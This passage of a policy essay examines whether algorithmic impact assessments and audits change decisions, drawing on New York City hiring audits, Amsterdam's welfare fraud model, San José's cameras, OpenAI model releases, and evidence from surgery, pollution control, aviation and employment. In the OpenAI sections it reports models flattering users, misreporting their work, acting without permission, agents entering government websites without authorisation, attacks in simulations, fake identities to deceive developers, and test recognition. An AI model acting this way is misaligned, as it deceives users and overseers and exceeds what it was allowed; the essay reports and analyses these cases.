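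The threat of federal enforcement may now be weaker. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that the main federal law on job discrimination conflicts with enforcement over disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent. Employers that feared the EEOC would then have less to lose by publishing audit results, but also less reason to fix a low ratio. They could still face private lawsuits.

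Higher fines would discourage employers from hiding audits, but would also give them a stronger reason to claim that the law does not cover them. Wright and colleagues therefore propose defining coverage by what a tool does, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, however much weight the employer gives the score. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register a compliant audit with the agency before using a tool, and having the agency keep all audits on one public page. Together, these changes would remove most of the uncertainty behind null compliance, because a missing audit would usually mean a violation.

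Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any figure would be arbitrary. This would turn a rule about paperwork into a rule about outcomes. The case for it is fairly good, since selection rates are easy to count, and Coglianese and Lazer look for ease of measurement in an outcome rule. But a minimum would do little good while employers can pool their data and auditors can measure scores at the median, because our lender could pass with a ratio of 0.92 and still interview three men for every woman.

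### Whether hiring became fairer

Defenders of the law can point to the data it made public. Gerchick and colleagues turned the scattered audits into an open dataset that other researchers can check and extend. Without the law, they could not have discovered how often applicants' race or sex is missing, or that some auditors test tools on invented people. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino criticize the law but call it an important step towards standard independent audits.

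Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure their results and discuss whether they need the software at all. One company told them it had decided not to use such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. The decision changed how the company hired there, but it may not have made hiring fairer, because the people who replaced the software could be more biased.

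Neither study measured who got jobs. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from the published audits whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The audits cover only one step in hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that a model's results may show who ranked highly without showing who received an offer.

A better test would be to send matched applications to employers in New York City and to similar employers just outside it, and compare the replies. Because the law is already in force, researchers would need older experiments to establish whether the two groups differed before 2023.

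New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including how the city hires them. It does not specifically require the department to measure discrimination. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

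## Cases in which an assessment did or did not change a decision

New York's published audits do not show what employers did after reading them. In four other cases, two in city government and two at OpenAI, enough is public to trace an assessment from the people who carried it out to the people who made the decision.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over from caseworkers the job of screening every welfare application and sending doubtful ones to investigators. Investigators could demand a flagged applicant's bank statements or turn up at her home, though a flag did not mean a refusal. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a larger share of investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment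 To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of tests that the city ran at the journalists' request.

The city judged fairness by comparing each group's false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden. They decided against comparing the share of flags that were wrong, because they thought it measured the model's efficiency and missed its effect on vulnerable groups.

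The choice mattered, as these results for the original model show:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who gave no cause for investigation (the false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch people were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged under the city's criterion, and 70% more likely when measured by the false positive rate. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch people were wrong, so the model treated them worse by that measure.

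The city tried the model on recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers tended to err against women and Dutch nationals instead.

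The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This nearly closed the gap by nationality but widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for. The City of Amsterdam wrote in a public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than its current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose cases for investigation better than its staff did.

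The Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, the consulting firm Deloitte and the city's own data protection officer reviewed and approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city in March 2022 to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped age and some other variables in response to the committee's comments but carried on, because the committee could only advise. Elected councillors learned of the pilot in March 2023 and did not get a vote. The authority to stop it lay with Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs.

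From June to August 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink ended the pilot in late November, and later said other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

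The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, a gap of 22% or more between the sexes would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged a third of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

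The pilot served its purpose by exposing problems that the tests on old applications had missed, and Amsterdam acted on them. It is less clear whether welfare applicants are now treated more fairly, because the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

### San José's street cameras

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to find out whether object detection software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove through one district, and companies used the pictures to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping. They also trained it to recognise tents and vehicles that people were living in.

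The city's digital privacy office expected objections and worked with Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which develops impact assessments together with the people a system may affect, so that community groups could comment before the city adopted the technology more widely. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents told the assessors they feared the city would use the software to punish people for living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know what the software was for, and some asked whether the city was doing enough about rising rents. Most of these residents worked for immigrants' rights, and the city itself contacted groups that represent homeless people.

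The assessors could report these concerns but not require the city to act on them. While they were still working, the Guardian ran a front-page story describing the pilot as the first of its kind in the country. Public reaction was fierce. The city then dropped lived-in vehicles and encampments from the project's goals and focused the project on road safety.

Young and Kneese give The Guardian much of the credit, writing that it raised many of the same concerns as the assessment but was better at getting the city to respond. Their account is believable because they have a professional interest in showing that impact assessments work. They may even understate the assessment's effect. Road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment, which may have helped the city decide what to do once the story had given it a reason to change course.

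City staff told the assessors that an earlier or more public assessment could have answered some of the newspaper's concerns. Young and Kneese recommend open hearings, early publication and direct access to senior decision-makers. But they see a problem with working through the press, because assessors usually need the developer's cooperation to examine a system.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

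OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence before the release. Automated tests covered personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and research on related problems was under way, but no test in the release process measured whether the model agreed with people too readily.

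The A/B test was a poor substitute. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and its A/B tests also measured ratings of this kind. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training will produce more flattery and the test will show an improvement. OpenAI thinks the new signal helped weaken another that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

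The people deciding on the launch therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few colleagues' unease. They relied on the numbers and went ahead, which OpenAI now calls the wrong decision. By Sunday, 27 April, two days after the release was complete, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

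OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also said that it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The promise about blocking is the most important, because under the old process a tester with a vague worry had to persuade colleagues to overrule their own metrics. A formal rule gives that tester more support, though OpenAI still decides whether the worry is serious enough to block a launch.

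### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model behaved poorly in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

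Despite these faults, the model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Both descriptions are partly right, since OpenAI intended to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

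OpenAI had the test results and the power to act on them. Earlier that month, in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it said it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. This is consistent with the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode, but it doesn't prove that the promise was the reason. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation, and a week before the announcement it had paused training of its most advanced models.

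Jackson doubts that the announcement was a publicity stunt, although calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. Investors had been reacting badly to safety worries, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. He credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks governments should make such decisions, because the next company may find the commercial cost too high.

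After the model was shelved, the public still had access to an unsafe one. Jackson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, published the same day, on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers.

OpenAI has disclosed little about GPT-6.1 Astra since. Recent updates to its *Deployment safety* page, which is for reports on the models the company deploys, include one on GPT-6.1 Terra but none on GPT-6.1 Astra. Reporting only on deployed models makes sense for customers, but it may leave less of a public record of models that fail than of models that pass.

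The gap became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the new model's safety report. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults Jain had described in GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may have been much more honest than the shelved one, or OpenAI may have accepted a weakness it had rejected two months earlier. Outsiders can't tell which without the shelved model's scores. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results less reassuring.

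### What seems to have made the difference

The cases only partly support the idea that an assessment matters most when it comes before an organisation has committed itself, measures the system in real use, and reaches someone who can stop the project.

| Assessment | Before launch? | In real use? | Could the recipient stop the project? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Yes | No | Yes, but the advice was not binding | Fewer variables, project continued |
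| Amsterdam's pilot | No | Yes | Yes | Project ended |
| San José's community assessment | Before wider use | No | Not directly | City changed its goals after a press story |
| GPT-4o tests before release | Yes | Yes, with a few users | Yes | Model released |
| GPT-4o monitoring after release | No | Yes | Yes | Model withdrawn |
| GPT-6.1 Astra alignment tests | Yes | No | Yes | Release cancelled |

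Assessments sometimes changed a decision even when they came late, and early ones did not always do so. Amsterdam stopped its project after four years of work, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after releasing it to everyone. Both could easily go back to what they had used before, because Amsterdam still had its caseworkers and OpenAI still had the old model. An early assessment is probably more valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, for example, it could not have recalled the model in a day.

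Where a test takes place matters only if the test measures the right thing. Measuring real use helped in Amsterdam, where it revealed a bias that the earlier tests had missed. It did not help before the GPT-4o release, because OpenAI measured what users liked, and part of the harm was giving them what they liked. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on internal tests alone.

Someone with authority made the final decision in every case, almost by definition, but the GPT-4o launch shows that getting an assessment to such a person isn't enough to change the decision. The cases differed in whether the organisation had decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Amsterdam had a written criterion, and its team knew that the project would be cancelled if they could not correct the bias. OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor on tests of honesty and permission. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy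 for GPT-4o and no rule about how much weight to give the testers' unease.

Most of the cases also involved outside pressure. Groot Wassink expected political criticism, San José faced a public outcry, and OpenAI shelved its model after a series of embarrassing incidents. Young and Kneese conclude that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to documented concerns. But documented concerns can add to outside pressure. Groot Wassink had reason to fear criticism partly because his own staff had produced figures that critics could use.

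### Why four cases cannot settle the question

These cases became public partly because of how they turned out, so they are a poor guide to how often assessments change decisions. Suppose organisations carry out 1,000 assessments, and 50 of them change a decision. If the public hears about 20 of those 50 and 20 of the other 950, assessments will seem to change decisions half the time, when the true figure is 5%. Public cases could also understate the rate. A team that drops a bad idea after an afternoon's discussion has no reason to announce it, so some of the most effective assessments may go unrecorded.

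Nobody can observe what would have happened under different circumstances. San José might have changed its plans after reading the finished assessment, or ignored it. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra if the same test results had arrived in a quieter month. To separate the effect of an assessment from other causes, a researcher would need to compare many similar decisions, some made with an assessment and some without.

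The evidence also comes largely from organizations with an interest in how these cases are described. OpenAI is the main source for both of its cases, and it chose which results to describe. Its account of GPT-4o is fairly convincing because the company admits a bad decision, but it does not estimate how many users were harmed. Amsterdam let outsiders check much more by sharing its code and several versions of the model, and by running the journalists' tests. But privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports had to trust the totals it received. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

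Developers could fix part of this problem with little effort. If OpenAI reported each year how many models its reviewers had examined, and how many releases it had then delayed, changed or cancelled, outsiders would at least know how unusual the GPT-6.1 Astra case was.

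## Evidence from medicine, aviation, pollution control and employment

AI companies rarely publish enough about their assessments for anyone to count how often they prevented harm. Other fields have better records. Hospitals count deaths after surgery, American factories report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release each year, and large American employers report the race and sex of their managers. Researchers have used these figures to test whether procedures improved results, in some cases over decades.

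### The surgical checklist

Surgeons who use the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist still decide how to operate, but the surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the first cut, for example, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour.

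*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including the United States, India and Tanzania. It compared outcomes for 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with outcomes for 3,955 patients afterwards. The results were so striking that thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before each of 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with a three-month period afterwards.

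| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The Ontario rates were lower from the start partly because about 60% of the patients went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the first study. Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives there, but almost certainly didn't cut deaths by nearly half.

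One explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room. This only partly addresses the problem, because staff would have known about the study even without an observer, since every hospital had agreed to take part and had a local leader for the project.

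The details of the first study also leave some doubt about how the checklist worked. Across all the hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which could explain many of the avoided infections. But one hospital in a rich country was already carrying out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of its patients. That figure hardly changed, yet the hospital's complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps team members talked to each other more, or something unrelated to the checklist had improved.

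The other main explanation is that Ontario's hospitals recorded the checklist more often than they properly used it. After June 2010 they reported using it in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist covered remarks by Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote an editorial on the study, under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death were 77% lower than before the checklist for those patients, but no lower for the rest. Much of that gap is probably because a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip items.

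Poor training may have contributed too. Ontario did not require formal team training. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had some kind of educational programme or other special effort, but this was evidently not enough. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and might have been keener on it, did no better than the others.

Later studies are mixed but mostly more encouraging than Ontario's. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts Ontario's rapid introduction of the checklist, with little organised support, with a sustained statewide effort in South Carolina that reduced mortality by 22%. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of Scottish hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery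 saw no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the fall. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of the programme may have contributed.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a study of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between checklist use and deaths within individual countries. A Chilean study, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, found almost 30% lower odds of death with the checklist and suggests that it may help most where hospitals have more room to improve. In the original eight-hospital study, deaths fell significantly only in the poorer countries, which offers some support for this. The checklist probably saves lives when teams use it seriously, but requiring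 hospitals to report its use has much less effect.

### Pollution plans and impact statements

The Massachusetts law that makes firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals seems to have been a great success. The *Toxics Use Reduction Act Overview* from TURI, a state institute that helps firms comply with the law, reports that companies in the state cut their use of such chemicals by 66% and their on-site releases by 92% between 1990 and 2016. These figures don't show how much of the reduction was due to planning, because factories may also have closed, moved elsewhere or installed cleaner equipment for other reasons.

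In *Are management-based regulations effective*, Bennear (2007) dealt with this problem by comparing states. Fourteen states adopted planning laws of this kind in the 1990s, and she followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without them. Suppose a plant covered by such a law cut its releases from 100 tons to 60, while similar plants elsewhere went from 100 to 75. The law would then account for 15 tons of the reduction instead of 40.

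Bennear found that plants under planning laws reduced their total releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at the source, for example by changing a production process to create less waste. This is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what a firm does even when the firm sets its own goals. It supports the theory behind management-based regulation better than any of the AI studies do.

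The result has limits. States that passed planning laws may have tightened other environmental rules at about the same time. Total pounds are a crude measure, because a pound of a mild solvent counts as much as a pound of something far more poisonous. And a plant's first plan is likely to include the cheapest reductions, so later plans may achieve less.

The plants also report these figures themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of state programme, found strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases. According to the paper, closer monitoring could also raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. A plant that has been underreporting may disclose more of its pollution once it expects an inspection, which could make an effective law appear to have failed.

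Researchers have much more difficulty establishing whether environmental impact statements change projects, because Congress imposed them on all federal agencies at once in 1970 and left no exempt agencies for comparison. They can check whether a road's route changed between the draft statement and construction, but the agency might have moved it because of a lawsuit, a budget cut or local protests. An agency that abandons a destructive plan before drafting a statement may leave no record of it. The case for impact statements therefore rests largely on individual projects and the judgement of people who worked on them, which is much weaker evidence than Bennear's.

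### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe, involved the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto a very hot pipe.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the crash for the government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that the people who produced the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

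A long record without an accident is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A fleet with a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year still has about a 55% chance of going 30 years without one (0.98³⁰). Engineers also changed the Nimrod's design during those years, adding another hot pipe in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989, so its early record provided little evidence of the risk in 2006.

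BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the fire hazard was in both groups. It deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from the ministry. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later classified the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash. Nobody can prove this, but it is plausible. A hot-air pipe had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, which would have given a competent team good reason to look at the pipes.

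In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. He complained that military safety cases in general gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that consultants made them long partly to justify their bills. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had made similar criticisms several years earlier.

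Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended making them shorter, having the armed forces write them instead of contractors, and giving a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that a system was safe. Anthropic's risk reports already have the sort of name he preferred, but a company can still start by assuming its system is safe, whatever it calls the document.

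Crash inquiries, like the AI cases, are poor evidence of how often assessments work, because investigators seldom study the aircraft that a good safety case may have saved. But Haddon-Cave's inquiry is strong evidence that a long, expensive document with an independent reviewer can miss the main danger. This matters for Google DeepMind, which already reviews safety cases, and for OpenAI, which has proposed them for training runs.

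### Diversity programmes

The evidence from employment is more systematic. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. It combined their annual reports to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace had introduced various diversity programmes. It then estimated how each programme changed the odds that a manager belonged to a particular group (the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it).

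| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for diversity | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Written affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear effect | +4% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear effect | −7% | No clear effect |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear effect | −8% |

Programmes that made particular people responsible for progress had the most consistent benefits. These include affirmative action plans, which normally set yearly goals and put an official in charge of meeting them. Training and ratings, which try to correct the biases of individual managers, did little and sometimes seemed to backfire. Training had better results for white women where the employer had also made someone responsible for diversity.

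The gains were real but small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were Black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. The data group nearly all managers together, so it is unclear whether anyone reached the top jobs.

Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide changes from year to year. This kept long-standing differences in employers' commitment to diversity from distorting the results, but a change in an employer's commitment still could. For example, a new chief executive might set up a diversity committee and start promoting more women in the same year, and the analysis would then attribute those promotions to the committee.

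*Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015), a later study of 816 workplaces, found that some popular procedures for preventing discrimination made it worse. Dobbin and colleagues' explanation is that managers resist rules that limit their discretion, such as compulsory job tests, but come to support a goal when they help to pursue it, for example by recruiting at historically Black colleges. They cite the meatpacking company Swift, where white managers in the 1950s used a neutral job test as cover for discrimination. The managers did not score Black workers' tests but told them they had failed, and promoted white workers without testing them.

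### Conditions for success

The more successful procedures usually gave someone the job of improving results and enough authority to do it. The diversity committees are the clearest example. In the Nimrod case, by contrast, three organisations shared the work, and each could assume that another had done it properly. The ministry had also given its part to a fairly junior employee.

Involving the people who do the work also seems to help. Surgical teams read the checklist aloud together, and each hospital in the original study adapted it to its own routine. The Nimrod's ground crews knew how the aircraft leaked and aged, but nobody asked them. At our lender, the equivalent experts are the loan officers and complaints staff, but a consultant could write an impressive impact assessment without speaking to them.

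The third condition is feedback on results. Before each hospital introduced the checklist, Haynes and colleagues told it where its care was falling short. Ontario's ministry published how often hospitals said they had used the checklist, which gave hospitals a reason to raise that number whether or not patients benefited. A lender would make a similar mistake if it published the percentage of its models with a completed impact assessment but not the rate of wrongful loan refusals.

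Outside inspection can strengthen these safeguards. In Kalev and colleagues' data, signing a federal contract, which legally required employers to practise affirmative action, did not by itself increase diversity among managers, apparently because employers also needed to believe that someone would check. A federal compliance review raised the odds of white women and Black men being managers by about 8% each. Discrimination lawsuits had positive effects for both groups and for Black women.

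These conditions are plausible, but nobody assigned them at random. A well-run hospital may be more likely to involve its staff and also to have fewer deaths, and copying its procedure would not make another hospital well run. Ontario's hospitals had educational programmes and a public reporting requirement, but the results were still disappointing.

### How well the comparison fits AI

AI systems change much faster than surgical operations or factories. The Ontario study covered about a year at each hospital, and surgeons were presumably doing most operations in much the same way at the end as at the start. OpenAI published its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If harm fell after OpenAI introduced a new review procedure, the cause might be the newer model rather than the procedure. A study as long as Kalev and colleagues', in which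 a typical workplace contributed 25 years of data, would cover many generations of AI.

Harms from AI are also harder to trace. A hospital knows when a patient dies after surgery, and can usually work out why. An applicant whom our lender wrongly refuses may never learn that a model was involved. When GPT-4o flattered its users, OpenAI could not count any bad decisions they made in their own lives as a result.

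Researchers in the other fields had an agreed measure, such as deaths, pounds of chemicals or the share of managers who were women. Those measures are imperfect, but few people would dispute that fewer deaths after surgery are an improvement. The fairness criteria used in lending conflict with one another, so a researcher has to choose one before judging whether a procedure worked.

These differences matter more for some AI systems than for others. Our lender is fairly similar to a hospital or an employer, because it makes thousands of comparable decisions and eventually learns how many of its loans people repay. The evidence on checklists and diversity programmes should therefore be a reasonable guide to what its procedures could achieve. A developer trying to prevent a catastrophe is more like the operator of the Nimrod, because years without a disaster may give it false confidence. The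 evidence on outcomes is also weakest for this kind of case.

AI companies have one advantage over hospitals, which is that their software can record how people use it. Ontario had to rely on hospitals to report that they had used the checklist, but the lender's software could record whether a loan officer opened an applicant's file, how long she kept it open and how often she overruled the model. These records would show if an officer had approved 300 recommendations without opening any files, though they would not prove that she had thought carefully about the files she did open.

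## How the documents are audited

The lender's records of who opened which file are useful only if someone examines them, preferably someone who did not handle the loans. An auditor can ask five questions about any of the lender's documents, from whether it exists to whether it reduced harm. The table applies these questions to the sample justification, in which the lender promised that its wrongful refusal rates for groups A and B would differ by at most two percentage points.

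| Question | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the justification exist? | A copy |
| Did someone approve it before the decision? | Dated drafts, the approval and the date on which the team settled on a cut-off |
| Did staff follow the procedure? | The lawyers' advice on separate cut-offs, and records of the yearly sample of flagged applicants who got loans |
| Are its claims true of the live system? | Decisions and repayments by group, from the version of the model now in use |
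| Did it reduce harm? | A comparison with similar lending without the justification |

An auditor can check in minutes that a document exists and what date it carries, but the date may prove little. If data scientists chose a cut-off in January and a manager approved the justification for it in March, a week before the launch, the reasons came after the decision. Early drafts and emails might reveal this.

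Checking the procedure takes longer. If loan officers filled the yearly random sample with the most promising flagged applicants, more of them would repay, and the model would look less accurate than it is. The auditor therefore needs to know how the lender drew the sample.

Testing the claim itself may be impossible with the data the lender has. Under its plan, the model flags 275 of every 1,000 applicants in group A. If the lender gives loans to 50 flagged applicants chosen at random and five repay, the best estimate is that the model wrongly flags 5.5% of creditworthy applicants in group A. But the sample is so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If the rate in group B is 5%, the gap could be well within the two-point limit or three times that limit.

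*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. When the data are inconclusive, a lender would pass if the auditor presumes that it complies, but fail if it has to prove that it does. Anyone who writes an audit rule should therefore decide who bears the burden of proof.

Even a gap of zero would not show that the justification had reduced harm. To test that, the auditor could compare branches that adopted the limit with those that adopted it a year later, and would have to count both the extra borrowers who defaulted and the wrongful refusals avoided. A routine yearly audit is unlikely to include a research study of this kind.

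### Who audits, and against what

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by people at Google, set out an influential early plan for internal audits. Under this plan, a team inside the company decides what to audit and maps who is building the system and whom it may affect. The team collects documents such as model cards, tests the system, and reviews the risks with the developers before launch. Internal auditors can see unfinished models and talk to anyone, but they work for the company they are auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) classes such audits as self-assessment, even when an outside contractor carries them out, unless there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest.

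Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", modelled on the audit of a company's accounts. An independent, accredited auditor checks a system against published criteria, each clear enough for the auditor to decide from the evidence whether the system meets it, and publishes at least part of the result. The auditor can test the system directly or check evidence that the company has produced. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on checking evidence, partly because it is cheaper for companies that already have an internal audit team. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be unable to judge the quality of those tests impartially.

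That argument has some force, but an auditor who only checks documents can end up approving whatever is submitted, as Lam and colleagues acknowledge. The Nimrod's independent adviser approved the safety work without reading the manufacturer's reports. Lam and colleagues work with BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, so they have experience of them but also a stake in their approach.

The comparison with accounting has limits too. An accountant can ask the bank to confirm a company's balance, and the profession has long-standing rules about what counts as income. Our lender's auditor has no outside record of which rejected applicants would have repaid, and no agreed definition of fairness. Requiring clear criteria may also lead auditors to ask easy questions, such as whether the lender calculated a ratio.

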